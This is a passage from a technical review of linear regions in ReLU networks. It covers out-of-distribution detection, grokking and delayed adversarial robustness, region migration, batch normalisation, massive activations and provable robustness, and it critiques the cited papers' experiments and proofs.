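They tested the method on OpenOOD, a standard benchmark for detecting unfamiliar images. "Far" images are very different from the training data, such as digits or textures, and "near" images show similar subjects. These are the AUCs for a ResNet-18 using one kind of measurement at a time, with a nearest-neighbour method based on real-valued activations for comparison:

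| Measurement | CIFAR-10, far | CIFAR-10, near | CIFAR-100, far | CIFAR-100, near |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of positions on | 0.958 | 0.902 | 0.872 | 0.721 |
| Lowest total | 0.943 | 0.905 | 0.864 | 0.779 |
| Highest total | 0.933 | 0.897 | 0.875 | 0.758 |
| Layer before the class scores | 0.925 | 0.900 | 0.835 | 0.796 |
| All combined | 0.945 | 0.907 | 0.880 | 0.775 |
| Nearest neighbours | 0.930 | 0.906 | 0.824 | 0.802 |

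The first three rows use the same channels, so they are the best available comparison between on/off states and strengths. The shares do best on far images for CIFAR-10 and clearly worst on near images for CIFAR-100. On/off states therefore seem to help when an image is very different from the training data, but to lose detail that matters when it is similar. Even this comparison favours activation patterns, because a share is a number between 0 and 1, while a pattern is a list of separate on/off states. Grouping the training images by their shares made little difference. It was the best choice in three of the four columns, by at most 0.002, and the worst in the fourth.

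Ranges from only the layer before the class scores do about as well as nearest neighbours, so much of the full method's advantage on far images comes from using more layers. When Yahiaoui and colleagues averaged the score over all classes, weighted by the network's probabilities, the AUC for far images on the full ImageNet rose from 0.918 to 0.951. SCALE, a method that rescales the network's activations, still did better on both far images (0.965) and near images (0.814 against 0.786).

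Other recent detectors use more than on/off states. In *Neuron Activation Coverage*, Liu, Tian and colleagues (2023) propose a measure that uses both a unit's output and its influence on the decision. They report better detection than 21 earlier methods on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet. Yahiaoui and colleagues also applied their method to two transformers, using the real-valued outputs of the last block instead of on/off states. On near images, the version that averages over classes reached AUCs of 0.823 and 0.830, compared with 0.801 and 0.790 for the best competing methods.

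## Do moving regions explain late generalisation and robustness?

A network's region boundaries keep moving after it has fitted its training data, and this may explain two kinds of delayed improvement. The better known is grokking, in which training accuracy becomes nearly perfect early on, but test accuracy stays poor for a long time and then rises sharply. Researchers first reported it in 2022, in small transformers learning arithmetic. The other is delayed robustness, in which a network starts to resist adversarial examples long after its test accuracy has levelled off. Humayun and colleagues described it in the 2024 paper that introduced the local complexity count.

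Grokking in the original sense seems to be rare outside specially arranged experiments. Jeffares and van der Schaar (2025), in *Not All Explanations for Deep Learning Phenomena Are Equally Valuable*, point out that it appears mostly on small algorithmic datasets and weakens as the dataset grows. On other kinds of data, researchers have had to induce it by making the initial weights far too large. The claim in the title of Humayun and colleagues' paper, that deep networks "always grok", depends on counting delayed robustness as grokking, because most of their networks learned to classify ordinary test images at the usual time.

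### Boundaries that gather at the decision boundary

Humayun and colleagues measured robustness mainly with projected gradient descent (PGD). This attack changes an image in small steps, each in a direction that increases the network's error, while keeping every pixel within a radius ε of its original value. They attacked the test images again and again during training and recorded the network's accuracy on the results. They also recorded the local complexity count, the number of unit boundaries that cut a small neighbourhood of an input, around training images, test images and random points. In networks with ordinary initial weights, the count near the data typically went through three phases:

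1. It fell soon after training began.
2. It rose, generally until the network had fitted its training set.
3. It fell again, late in training.

The clearest example is a network with four layers of 200 units, trained on 1,000 MNIST images for 100,000 steps. The second fall started after about 10,000 steps, and accuracy on adversarial examples began to rise around the same time. In a ResNet18 trained on CIFAR-10, adversarial accuracy also began to rise after about 10,000 steps, and by 200,000 steps it almost equalled ordinary test accuracy. Convolutional networks on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, a ResNet18 on a ten-class subset of ImageNet, and a transformer trained on Shakespeare behaved similarly.

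In the MNIST network, the count also fell around random points, so the region boundaries must have moved to places the count did not cover. SplineCam pictures of a plane through three training images showed region boundaries crowded along the decision boundary, with large regions around the images. Humayun and colleagues call this movement region migration. In another MNIST network, they counted the regions in four patches of equal area late in training. The two patches near the decision boundary held 123,156 and 88,362 regions, while the two further away held 33,273 and 32,018.

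A classifier's output has to change quickly between classes and can stay nearly linear elsewhere, so region boundaries are most useful where the classes meet. This explains where the boundaries should go, but not why they move there so late.

### What brings the effect forward or delays it

Humayun and colleagues varied the training conditions and recorded how the timing of delayed robustness changed:

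| Change | Network and data | Effect on delayed robustness |
|---|---|---|
| Images per update, 64 to 512 | ResNet18, CIFAR-10 | Earlier |
| Depth, 2 to 6 layers | Fully connected, MNIST | Earlier |
| Width, 20 to 2,000 units | Fully connected, MNIST | Earlier |
| Training images, 1,000 to 60,000 | Fully connected, MNIST | Earlier |
| Randomly labelled images, 1,000 to 60,000 | Fully connected, MNIST | Later |
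| Weight decay, 0 to 1 | Fully connected, MNIST | Later |
| Batch normalisation added | ResNet18 and another convolutional network, CIFAR-10 | Absent or much later |

The result for weight decay, which shrinks the weights slightly at every step, is the least reliable. Elsewhere in the paper, Humayun and colleagues write that weight decay can make migration happen earlier or later, depending on the amount. They also attribute the same curves to a convolutional network on CIFAR-10 in one place and to a fully connected network on MNIST in another.

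Region migration still occurred when networks had to memorise randomly labelled images. Local complexity rose for longer before migration when there were more of these images. Networks trained on random labels can do no better than chance on new images, so region migration can happen without generalisation.

Networks can also generalise without migration. In MNIST networks of every depth tested, test accuracy peaked during the first fall in local complexity, long before the boundaries migrated. In convolutional networks on CIFAR-10, test accuracy peaked while local complexity was rising. Migration therefore can't explain why ordinary networks do well on test data. At most, it could explain robustness, and test accuracy in the unusual cases where it improves late.

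Humayun and colleagues multiplied the initial weights of an MNIST network by eight, which made test accuracy and robustness both improve late in training. Robustness rose and fell in waves, and at each peak the boundaries between linear regions were most concentrated around the decision boundary. In a transformer that learned modular addition, the region boundaries of the feed-forward layers moved away from the data during grokking.

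### Does migration cause the improvement?

In every run that Humayun and colleagues report, the second fall in local complexity came before the late improvement, but this order doesn't show that one caused the other. Both could result, for example, from training slowly widening the gap between the correct class's score and the others, which could move boundaries first and make the network noticeably more robust later. Humayun and colleagues acknowledge that they don't know why a network stops gathering boundaries around its data and starts removing them, or why this takes so long. Without a theory of the timing, nobody can use migration to predict whether or when a new network will become robust.

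A large region also doesn't guarantee robustness, because the class can change inside it, as it did in the three-unit network. If an attacker can change every pixel by up to ε, the gap between two class scores can shrink by ε times the sum of the absolute differences between their coefficients. With 3,072 pixel values, coefficient differences of 0.01 and ε = 0.03, the gap can shrink by 0.92. If the top class leads by 0.5, the prediction could therefore change without the image crossing any unit's boundary.

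In *GrokAlign*, Walker, Humayun and colleagues (2025) therefore look at the local linear map inside the region. Three of the four authors also wrote or contributed to the paper on region migration, so the same group is revising its explanation. Suppose a map has no offset, and let w be the difference between its coefficients for two classes. The distance from an input x to the nearest point where the two scores are equal is the length of x multiplied by the cosine of the angle between x and w. For x = (3, 4), which has length 5, that distance is 5 when w = (3, 4), 3 when w = (1, 0), and about 0.9 when w = (4, −2).

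A map is therefore most robust when its coefficients point in the same direction as the input, which Walker and colleagues call alignment. They prove that if a network minimises its training error while the size of its maps is limited and their offsets are zero, every row of the map at a training example is a multiple of that example. They conclude that alignment causes both grokking and delayed robustness. However, the distances above assume that the same map applies all the way to the decision boundary, and in a real network it may change at the next unit's boundary. Large regions and aligned maps could therefore both contribute to robustness.

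Walker and colleagues also tested their explanation by intervening in training with GrokAlign, a method that penalises the size of the maps at the training examples. On MNIST with oversized initial weights, the penalty let networks reach 85 per cent test accuracy in about 7.6 times fewer steps with one common measure of training error, and 1.7 times fewer with another. When they instead used the penalty to keep the maps large, the network never generalised. These results are stronger evidence of a cause than the order of events, but changing the size of the maps may also move the boundaries, so the experiment doesn't show which of the two matters.

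One of their networks is a counterexample to the claim that training always leads to robustness. They trained a convolutional network without biases on 1,024 CIFAR-10 images for 36,000 steps. Its accuracy under attack fell during training with weight decay alone but improved with GrokAlign. A longer run might have reversed the decline, since the ResNet18 in the earlier study took 200,000 steps to reach its final robustness.

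*Adversarial Training Can Provably Improve Robustness* (2024) proves that, on a simplified model of image data, ordinary training for a specified number of steps gives nearly perfect test accuracy, but an adversarial change still fools the network almost every time. The theorem applies only to the network at that point, so it too leaves open the possibility that the network becomes robust much later in training.

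### Other explanations of grokking

Several explanations of grokking don't involve regions. The simplest is based on the size of the weights. A network with very large initial weights can fit its training examples without learning any useful features, and weight decay then has to shrink the weights for a long time before the network finds a solution that generalises. This explains why oversized initial weights induce grokking, but it can't explain every case. In *Grokking at the Edge of Numerical Stability* (2025), networks grokked without weight decay or other regularisation once the rounding errors that had stopped them from learning were prevented. The paper concludes that grokking doesn't require the weight norm (the overall size of the weights) to fall.

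Another explanation is that two circuits compete inside the network. One develops quickly and memorises the training examples. The other develops slowly and also works on new examples. Weight decay gradually favours the second circuit because it needs smaller weights to produce the same scores. This explanation has an advantage on modular addition because researchers have worked out the algorithm that the network learns, whereas fewer boundaries near the data show only that the function has become simpler there.

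Humayun and colleagues argue that the two views agree. They treat the active units in each region as a circuit, so as regions migrate, fewer different circuits remain near the data, much as the memorising mechanism disappears late in grokking. But this argument relies on the broad sense of "circuit", which covers every active unit.

Weight decay could help to separate these explanations. If it drives grokking by shrinking the weights or by favouring the more efficient circuit, more weight decay should usually make grokking happen earlier. Humayun and colleagues, however, report in their summary that more weight decay delays robustness. Their weight-decay results are inconsistent, so this suggests only weakly that delayed robustness and delayed test accuracy have different causes.

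Delayed test accuracy may not have a single cause. GrokAlign greatly sped up grokking on MNIST, but not in a transformer learning modular addition. It did help the transformer learn sooner when Walker and colleagues kept the vectors that represent its inputs and outputs fixed. They suggest that the penalty pushes the network towards treating the task as classification, which conflicts with the algorithm it would otherwise learn.

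### How strong were the attacks?

It would be remarkable if a network trained in the ordinary way were almost as accurate on adversarial images as on normal ones. Standard CIFAR-10 classifiers usually get almost everything wrong under PGD with a radius of 8/255 (about 0.03), the smallest of the radii that Humayun and colleagues list, which go up to 0.20. However, outside MNIST they used only ten steps of 0.0156, so the attack could change a pixel by at most 0.156 from its starting value. If the attack started from the original image, it could not make the full change allowed by the two largest radii, 0.16 and 0.20.

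PGD can also fail against a network that isn't robust. It uses the gradient of the network's error to choose how to change the input, but when the network is extremely confident, that error can be so small that the computer rounds it to zero. The gradient then vanishes and the attack stops, even if a small change to the input would fool the network. The rounding errors in *Grokking at the Edge of Numerical Stability* arise similarly, when some class scores become much larger than others. Humayun and colleagues trained their CIFAR-10 networks for a very long time without weight decay, which makes extreme confidence more likely.

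AutoAttack is a better test because it combines several attacks, including one that uses no gradients. Humayun and colleagues report that accuracy under AutoAttack also increased late in training, and they take this to show the "universality" of delayed robustness. But they present only one such check, which is not enough to establish universality.

An independent group at Cambridge and Oxford has since run a larger set of experiments, using AutoAttack throughout (Fahradyan, Ali and colleagues, 2026, *Understanding the Importance of Massive Activations through Adversarial Robustness*). They again found that robustness increased as local complexity fell. Their networks included a fully connected network with residual connections, a ResNet18, two vision transformers and several language models. This makes it unlikely that delayed robustness results only from a flaw in PGD.

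But Fahradyan and colleagues used tiny radii. For the ResNet18 and the vision transformers, they used ε = 0.0025, twelve times smaller than the smallest radius in the original study. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, this is less than the difference between neighbouring brightness levels in an ordinary digital image (1/255, or about 0.004). On MNIST they used 0.03, a tenth of the usual radius in robustness studies. They also ran the gradient-based parts of the attack for 10 steps instead of the usual 100. Their replication therefore supports a late increase in robustness to very small changes, but it doesn't confirm that ordinary training eventually protects against attacks of the usual size.

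### Batch normalisation keeps boundaries near the data

None of the networks in Humayun and colleagues' main experiments use batch normalisation, although most convolutional classifiers do. When they added it to a convolutional network on CIFAR-10, local complexity was higher and accuracy on adversarial examples no longer rose late in training. Local complexity did eventually fall somewhat, so there was limited migration without the gain in robustness. In a ResNet18 with batch normalisation trained on the full ImageNet collection, local complexity kept rising, with no sign of migration.

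The reason is how batch normalisation places boundaries. During training, it takes each unit's total, subtracts the average over the current batch of examples and divides by the standard deviation. It then multiplies by a learned scale γ and adds a learned shift β. Suppose three images give a unit totals of 7, 8 and 9. Without batch normalisation, the unit is on for all three, and its boundary may be far from any of them. Normalising turns the totals into −1.22, 0 and 1.22. With γ = 1 and β = 0, the boundary passes through the average of the batch and separates the first image from the third. Balestriero and Baraniuk had earlier proved that subtracting the average minimises the mean squared distance between the boundary and the batch.

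Training usually moves γ and β away from these starting values. *Training-Time Batch Normalization Reshapes Local Partition Geometry in Piecewise-Affine Networks* (Qi, Wei and colleagues, 2026) extends the analysis to cover this. In a ReLU layer, the boundary lies where a unit's original total is β/γ standard deviations below its batch average, ignoring the tiny constant that prevents division by zero. With β = 0.5 and γ = 1, the boundary in the example above moves only to a total of 7.59. The unit's original bias has no effect, because subtracting the average cancels it. Without batch normalisation, the bias can put the boundary anywhere, including far from all the data.

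Qi and colleagues then trained matching networks with and without batch normalisation on small two-dimensional datasets. They counted every region in a square around the centre of the data, averaging over ten runs:

| Data | Hidden layers | Without | With |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five classes, Gaussian cloud | One of 128 units | 2,238 | 6,552 |
| Two crescents | One of 128 units | 3,968 | 6,784 |
| Random points | One of 128 units | 2,953 | 5,830 |
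| Five classes, Gaussian cloud | Three of 128 units | 29,351 | 161,100 |
| Two crescents | Three of 64 units | 5,868 | 30,434 |
| Random points | Five of 32 units | 2,617 | 38,255 |

In the networks with one hidden layer, most of the extra regions come from boundary lines crossing one another. Each line that enters the square adds one region, plus one for every crossing inside the square. Without crossings, 128 lines can add at most 128 regions, but batch normalisation added between 2,816 and 4,314. Lines that pass close to the centre of the data tend to cross there, so moving lines inwards increases the number of regions much faster than the number of lines in the square.

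Qi and colleagues could not feasibly count regions for networks trained on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and TinyImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet. For each of three layers, they instead measured the share of boundaries that cut a box around the average of the data. At every box radius from 0.01 upwards, the share was at least as high with batch normalisation as without it. But the average of many images may be far from all of them, so this result doesn't establish that more boundaries pass close to individual images, which is what the local complexity count measures. They also don't prove that trained networks must have more regions with batch normalisation, but test this as a hypothesis in their experiments.

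Batch normalisation is the closest thing to an intervention on the boundaries in Humayun and colleagues' study, and it removed delayed robustness, as their explanation predicts. But it also changes the scale of the signals in the network and the speed of learning, so the boundaries may not be the reason. Delayed robustness is also less relevant to convolutional networks in ordinary use, because most of them include batch normalisation.

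### A few very large activations

Transformers normally use layer normalisation instead, which rescales each example separately. Fahradyan and colleagues found that it does not prevent delayed robustness. They trace region migration, in transformers and other networks, to massive activations, which are a few entries in a hidden vector that grow orders of magnitude larger than the rest. Researchers first described them in large language models, but Fahradyan and colleagues also found them in image classifiers, with values of about 15,000 in a ResNet18. In most of their networks, the large entries appear in an early layer, and residual connections carry them through later layers.

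Their argument uses the distance from a hidden vector to a unit's boundary, which is the absolute value of the unit's total divided by the length of its weight vector. Take a unit with weights (0.6, 0.8) and no bias. For the hidden vector (1, −0.5), the total is 0.2, and because the weight vector has length 1, the distance is also 0.2. If the first entry grows to 100, the distance becomes 59.6. The hidden vector has moved away from a fixed boundary, but in the input space it looks as if the boundary had moved away from the data.

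In the fully connected MNIST network, images of the same digit had large activations in the same positions, and these positions differed between digits. Fahradyan and colleagues suggest that the network maps each class to its own part of the hidden space, away from the boundaries, which would leave the boundaries concentrated between the classes.

If one activation in the hidden vector is large enough, the input is provably at least a chosen distance from every boundary, under two assumptions. That activation must exceed the rest of the vector by some factor, and every unit must give it enough weight that the other activations cannot cancel its effect. A unit with weights (0, 1), for example, gives the first activation no weight, so its boundary gets no further away however large that activation grows.

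The second assumption is demanding because it applies to every unit in every layer. In a layer of 200 units that each read 200 entries through random weights, the unit least sensitive to the large entry typically gives it a weight about 1/2,000 the length of its whole weight vector. The large entry would then have to be roughly 2,000 times the length of the rest of the hidden vector. Trained weights may be more favourable, but the theorem doesn't show that they are.

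The required distance also grows with depth, because each layer can magnify a small change in the input. If each layer can double the change, the proof requires the twelfth layer's boundaries to be 2¹¹ = 2,048 times as far away as the first layer's.

The theorem also covers only fully connected networks with residual connections, and Fahradyan and colleagues acknowledge that it leaves out attention and normalisation. This matters for transformers because layer normalisation divides a hidden vector by its standard deviation, so one huge entry can't make the next units' totals huge. A huge entry could still have a similar effect, because dividing by the larger standard deviation shrinks all the other entries and any change an attacker makes to them.

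The size of an activation can't be the whole explanation, even where the theorem applies. In a network without normalisation, one could make the large entry 1,000 times smaller in every layer and the weights applied to it 1,000 times larger. The network would compute the same function, with the same boundaries in its input space and the same robustness, but without the massive activation. The boundaries and robustness depend on how much the entry contributes to the units' totals.

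### Removing the large activations

To test whether massive activations cause region migration, Fahradyan and colleagues set the largest ones to zero in trained networks. As a control, they set the same number of randomly chosen activations to zero. Because removing the large activations reduced ordinary accuracy, they measured consistency, the percentage of predictions that stay the same under attack whether or not they are correct. The GPT is the small model trained on Shakespeare, and Pythia 160M belongs to a family of openly available language models:

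| Network | Activations set to zero | Accuracy (%) | Consistency (%) | Local complexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small vision transformer | None | 71.9 | 39.8 | 47.55 |
| | Largest 4 | 59.4 | 21.9 | 61.97 |
| | Random 4 | 71.7 | 38.8 | 47.20 |
| GPT | None | 63.5 | 59.4 | 11.65 |
| | Largest 4 | 26.0 | 2.0 | 43.09 |
| | Random 4 | 63.7 | 57.3 | 11.62 |
| Pythia 160M | None | 41.2 | 6.6 | 2,483 |
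| | Largest 6 | 21.1 | 1.0 | 3,256 |
| | Random 6 | 40.6 | 6.1 | 2,518 |

The change in local complexity is good evidence that the large activations keep inputs away from boundaries in these networks. Removing the dominant activation from the MNIST network similarly raised the number of regions in a slice through its last layer's input space from 3,083 to 4,558.

The drop in consistency is harder to interpret. Setting the four largest activations to zero reduced the GPT's accuracy by more than half, so the attack was run on a badly damaged network, whose predictions might be easy to change for many reasons. Zeroing random activations is a weak control because most are small and removing them does almost no damage. A fairer control would reduce accuracy by the same amount but leave the large activations in place. If consistency then stayed high, the loss of robustness would be more clearly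 due to the missing activations and the boundaries they had kept away.

Pythia 160M had little robustness to lose, since the attack changed more than 93 per cent of its predictions even with all its activations intact. During the training of the larger Pythia 1.4B, massive activations grew as local complexity fell and accuracy under attack rose. These changes came relatively early, so the delay in robustness was much less evident. Fahradyan and colleagues suspect this is because the Pythia models were trained on far more data, which would fit the earlier finding that more data makes migration happen earlier.

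In the language models, the attacks changed the tokens' embeddings, not the text. Someone typing a prompt can't make such changes, so we can infer little from these results about misleading prompts. The results also depend on the scale of the embeddings, which the model learns. If the embeddings grow during training, an attack of fixed radius becomes weaker relative to them, and a neighbourhood of fixed size crosses fewer boundaries. Robustness would then rise as local complexity fell, even if the partition kept the same shape. Scaling the attack radius and neighbourhood size in proportion to the length of the embeddings would show how much of the trend remains.

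## Why would sparse boundaries near the data go with robust solutions?

Late in training, networks often become more robust as the boundaries near their data become sparser. Patel and Montúfar (2025) try to explain this mathematically in *On the Local Complexity of Linear Regions in Deep ReLU Networks*. They define a local complexity density, the amount of boundary per unit of volume around the data, and connect it to how many dimensions a network's learned features have, how steep its function is, and how large its weights are.

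### The expected amount of boundary

The definition has four steps:

1. Add independent Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to the bias of every hidden unit.
2. Measure the boundary inside a small ball around an input. With one input variable this is a number of points, with two a length, and with three an area.
3. Average over the noise, divide by the volume of the ball, and let the ball shrink to nothing.
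4. Average the result over the data.

Without the noise, the answer would be zero for almost every input, because a small enough ball almost never contains a boundary. The noise blurs each boundary into a band, so an input near a boundary gets a high value and an input far from all boundaries gets a low one.

The definition counts only boundaries where the network's gradient changes. In the three-unit network from the start, for example, the boundaries of h1 and h2 count only where g is on.

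To turn this into a formula, write each unit's total as s(x) − t, where s(x) is the weighted sum of its inputs and t is its threshold (the bias with its sign reversed). Let ρ be the probability density of the noisy threshold. Patel and Montúfar prove that the local complexity density is

Σᵢ E[ |∇sᵢ(x)| · ρᵢ(sᵢ(x)) · aᵢ(x) ]

where the sum runs over all hidden units and E is the average over the noise and the data. The factor aᵢ(x) is 1 if a chain of active units connects unit i to the output, and 0 otherwise.

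A single unit with one input, weight 1, bias 0 and σ = 0.1 has its boundary at the noisy threshold t. The probability that the boundary falls within a small distance r of x is about 2r · ρ(x). Dividing by the interval's length, 2r, gives a density of ρ(x), which is 3.99 at x = 0 and 0.044 at x = 0.3, three standard deviations away. With weight w, the boundary lies at t/w and the density becomes |w| · ρ(wx). With more inputs, the gradient length replaces |w|.

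The amount of boundary and the number of regions are different quantities. Wei and colleagues prove that a small convex neighbourhood cut by k units contains at least k + 1 regions, and more if the boundaries cross inside it.

### Rescaling a unit changes the density

Doubling the unit's weight leaves its boundary at zero but doubles the density there to 7.98. Halving the unit's outgoing weight then restores the original function. Two networks that compute the same function, with the same regions, can therefore have different local complexity densities.

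This happens because the noise stays the same size while the weight doubles, so the noise moves the boundary only half as far. The band gets taller and narrower. At x = 0.3, the density falls from 0.044 to about 0.0000001. If the data were spread evenly between −1 and 1, these changes would cancel and the average density would be 0.5 for both weights. But if the data leave a gap around the boundary, larger weights can reduce the density almost to zero without moving the boundary. So a fall in density during training doesn't prove that boundaries have moved away from the data.

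Patel and Montúfar don't discuss this, though they show maps of the density for σ = 0.025, 0.05 and 0.1. In a network with one hidden layer, halving σ has the same effect as doubling every hidden weight and bias. The local complexity count that Humayun and colleagues used doesn't have this problem, because it depends only on the signs of the units' totals, so results about the density don't automatically apply to the count.

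### Features with few dimensions

Patel and Montúfar define the local rank of a layer as the number of independent directions in which its totals can move when the input changes slightly, averaged over the data. If 200 units all respond to the same combination of inputs, the local rank is 1. In practice, they take the layer's Jacobian (the table of its units' gradients) and count the singular values that are at least some small ε.

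They then prove an upper limit on the density:

density ≤ n · P · Σₗ √(G² · Rₗ + ε² · wₗ)

Here n is the number of inputs, P is the peak of the noise density (3.99 for σ = 0.1), and G is an upper limit on how steeply any layer responds to the input. Rₗ is the approximate local rank of layer l and wₗ is its width.

The proof replaces ρ with its peak P, which leaves P times the sum of the units' gradient lengths. In each layer, the sum of the squared gradient lengths equals the sum of the squared singular values. At most Rₗ of those singular values reach ε, and none exceeds G, which gives the expression under the square root.

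The step from squared lengths back to lengths contains a mistake. If 100 units all have gradient 1 with respect to a single input, their lengths add up to 100, but the root of the summed squares is only 10. The published limit multiplies by n, the number of inputs, which is 1 here and doesn't make up the difference. The correct factor is the square root of the layer's width, so the published limit still holds when n is at least that large. The networks where Patel and Montúfar measured local rank meet this condition, with 100 or 784 inputs and 200 units per layer.

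A low local rank doesn't guarantee few boundaries, because a layer with rank 1 can still place 200 parallel boundaries through the data. When ε is close to zero, reducing the rank from 200 to 1 lowers that layer's contribution to the limit by a factor of about 14, but the limit still depends on steepness.

The main experiment trained a four-layer network to predict two correlated Gaussian variables from 100 others. Over six runs, the correlation between local rank and local complexity density was 0.85 in the second layer, 0.96 in the third and 0.99 in the fourth. But the best prediction for jointly Gaussian variables is a linear function, and here it has only two outputs. A network can solve this task with low-rank features and no boundaries near the data, so it is unsurprising that both measures fell. On 1,000 MNIST images, local rank followed a less simple pattern, though it dropped at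 about the same time as the late fall in density and the rise in robustness.

### From boundaries to steepness

Sparse boundaries near the data are linked to robustness through what Patel and Montúfar call total variation, the average length of the output's gradient over the data. A network with low total variation is nearly flat around most inputs.

Any change in the output has to pass through each layer, so the length of the output's gradient is at most C times the sum of the lengths of the units' gradients in a layer, where C limits the steepness of the rest of the network. The same gradient lengths appear in the formula for the density of boundaries. If the units respond weakly to the input, the function is flat and, other things being equal, there is less boundary near the data.

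To get from the density to total variation, however, the proof has to rule out units that are steep but have no boundary nearby. Its result for a network with L layers is

TV · L · c / C − corrections ≤ density, with c = P · e^(−η²/2σ²)

where TV is the total variation and η is a number that can be chosen freely. One correction covers units whose totals are further than η from zero. Another covers units with no active path to the output, which are rare in wide networks.

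By the inequality, a low density limits the total variation, but the limit is extremely weak. The corrections generally stay small only if η is at least as large as a typical unit's total. With totals around 1 and σ = 0.1, c is about 8 × 10⁻²².

The single unit with weight 1 shows why the limit can't be much stronger. If all the data lie between 1 and 2, the density is below 10⁻²¹, yet the slope is 1 at every data point. A steep function can have sparse boundaries near the data as long as it is linear there. Conversely, a nearly flat function can have many boundaries near the data.

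Patel and Montúfar tested the connection on 1,000 MNIST images, using a network with four layers of 200 units. With initial weights twice the usual size, density and total variation both fell late in training while accuracy under attack rose. With ordinary initial weights, density still fell and robustness improved, but total variation spiked late in training. They attribute the spike to an increase in C, which the inequality allows.

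That may keep the inequality valid, but a flatter function can't explain why a network becomes more robust while its gradients grow. More likely, the gap between the class scores grew faster than the gradients did. Total variation doesn't include this gap, so it depends on the scale of the scores, as absolute deviation does.

Their check of the inequality over eight runs is also uncertain, because they estimate C from products of the weight matrices. Opposite weights can cancel in such a product even when the ReLUs stop them from cancelling in the network. For example, ReLU(h) + ReLU(−h) has a slope of 1 or −1 everywhere except at zero, but the product of its weight matrices is zero.

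### What average steepness leaves open

For networks with one input variable, Patel and Montúfar prove that low total variation can rule out adversarial examples. Suppose the score at an input is above γ, and the class changes when the score falls below zero. If an adversarial example lies within a given distance of the input, the score must fall by more than γ between the two, so the total variation is greater than γ times the lowest data density within that distance.

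This condition is strict, so the guarantee is useful only when the score changes mostly where data are rare. If the data are spread evenly from 0 to 10, their density is 0.1, so a score above 1 needs a total variation of at most 0.1. The score then can't change by more than 1 over the whole range, so every input gets the same class.

There is no such guarantee when the input has many dimensions, because the average gradient can be small even if the score has a small, steep dip. Suppose the data fill a ten-dimensional cube with sides of length 1, and the score is 1 everywhere except within 0.1 of one point, where it drops steadily to −1. The slope inside the dip is 20, but the dip takes up so little of the cube that the average gradient is about 5 × 10⁻⁹. An input at the edge of the dip is still only 0.05 from the point where the score crosses zero and the class changes.

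Patel and Montúfar also argue that small gradients make it harder for attacks such as PGD to find adversarial examples, but these examples may still exist when an attack fails.

None of the results limits test error either, since a constant output has zero density and zero total variation but can still have high test error. Patel and Montúfar leave a bound on the generalisation gap to future research.

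### Do small weights keep boundaries sparse?

If units with small gradients produce little boundary, training that shrinks the weights should make boundaries sparser. Patel and Montúfar express this using a function's representation cost, which is the smallest weight norm that a network of the given design needs to compute it. They state that a power of this cost limits how dense the boundaries can be.

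The rescaled unit is a counterexample to that statement. Increasing its weight while shrinking its outgoing weight leaves the function, and therefore the representation cost, unchanged. With data close to the boundary, the stated limit fails once the weight exceeds 2. The proof derives a limit for one set of weights, then takes the smallest value over all networks that compute the same function, even though those networks have different densities. A limit based on the network's actual weights does hold, with a larger constant than the published one.

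Patel and Montúfar also connect the density to the rank of the weight matrices. Earlier work showed that if a deep network separates two classes by a fixed margin with the smallest possible weights, its matrices tend to be close to low rank. They use this to derive an upper bound on the density at that solution, but they acknowledge that the bound applies only at the global optimum, which training may never reach.

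They explain the timing in two stages. Early in training, the weights may barely move, in which case the density also barely changes, as they prove for a network with one hidden layer. Later, weight decay takes over and pushes the network towards solutions with small weights. If the weight norm settles as an existing theory of grokking predicts, the density is at most a multiple of log(1/λ), where λ is the strength of weight decay. Reducing λ from 0.1 to 0.001 therefore only triples this bound. They present the argument as a heuristic because the grokking theory assumes smooth networks, and ReLU networks aren't smooth.

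They checked it on part of MNIST, using a network with one hidden layer of 1,000 units. The predicted quantity accounted for about 70 per cent of the variation in final density between runs, and stronger weight decay seemed to make the late fall come earlier. Humayun and colleagues report the opposite effect for robustness in their summary. The account also doesn't cover their CIFAR-10 networks, which they trained without weight decay.

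It doesn't carry over to batch normalisation either. Multiplying all of a unit's incoming weights by the same number has almost no effect, because the normalisation divides that number out, so small weights no longer imply small gradients. Qi and colleagues prove that batch normalisation guarantees a minimum number of regions around the average of a batch, whatever the units' original biases are, whereas only one region is guaranteed without it.

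*Affine Geometry of Gaussian ReLU Networks via Conditional Kac-Rice Formulas* (2026) also studies boundary geometry theoretically, but in networks with random weights rather than trained ones.

### Larger regions make robustness provable

An older line of work gives a guarantee for each input instead of an average. In *Provable Robustness of ReLU networks via Maximization of Linear Regions*, Croce, Andriushchenko and Hein (2018) compare the distance from an input to the edge of its linear region with the distance at which the region's linear map, extended beyond the region, would change the class. If the second distance is shorter, it is exactly the size of the smallest change that can fool the network. Otherwise, the distance to the edge is a safe radius, because the class can't change inside it.

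In the three-unit network, suppose again that outputs above 1 mean class A. At (2, 0.5), the region's edge is 1 away and the nearest change of class is 0.5 away, so the guaranteed radius of 0.5 is exact. At (2, 1.9), the region's edge is 0.07 away, so the guaranteed radius is 0.07, although the nearest change of class is 0.64 away. Small regions make the guarantee weak even when the network is robust.

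Croce and colleagues therefore add a penalty during training when either distance is too short. The table gives their results for convolutional networks, in per cent. An attacker could change each pixel by up to 0.1 on MNIST and 2/255 on CIFAR-10. The lower figure for error under attack comes from attacks that succeeded, and the upper figure is what the researchers could prove:

| Training | MNIST, test error | MNIST, error under attack | CIFAR-10, test error | CIFAR-10, error under attack |
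|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.9 | 74–100 | 24.6 | 91–100 |
| On adversarial examples | 0.8 | 3–100 | 27.0 | 52.5–88.5 |
| With the distance penalty | 1.7 | 6.0 | 34.6 | 57.5–61.0 |
| Both | 1.2 | 3.6 | 35.4 | 47.9–54.2 |

Training on adversarial examples already made the MNIST network hard to attack, and adding the penalty made its robustness provable. On CIFAR-10 the penalty also improved measured robustness, but ordinary test error rose from 27.0 to 35.4 per cent, so larger regions did not come with better generalisation there.

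Croce and colleagues tested what the regions contributed by training six pairs of networks. Both networks in each pair were trained with the part of the penalty that moves the decision boundary away, but only one was trained with the part that enlarges the regions. Enlarging the regions increased the average provable distance in all six pairs. The distance that an actual attack needed increased in three pairs, stayed the same in one and decreased in two. For example, in the MNIST network with one hidden layer, the provable distance rose from 0.35 to 0.69, while the attack needed 1.69 in both cases. Large regions make robustness easier to prove, but the evidence that they make a network more robust is mixed.

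Robustness is easier to prove when fewer boundaries lie near the data, because a solver has to consider both states of every unit that might switch within the allowed change to the input. For 1,000 MNIST images, the solver Croce and colleagues used took almost 2,000 minutes on an ordinary network and between 35 and 79 minutes on networks trained with the penalty.

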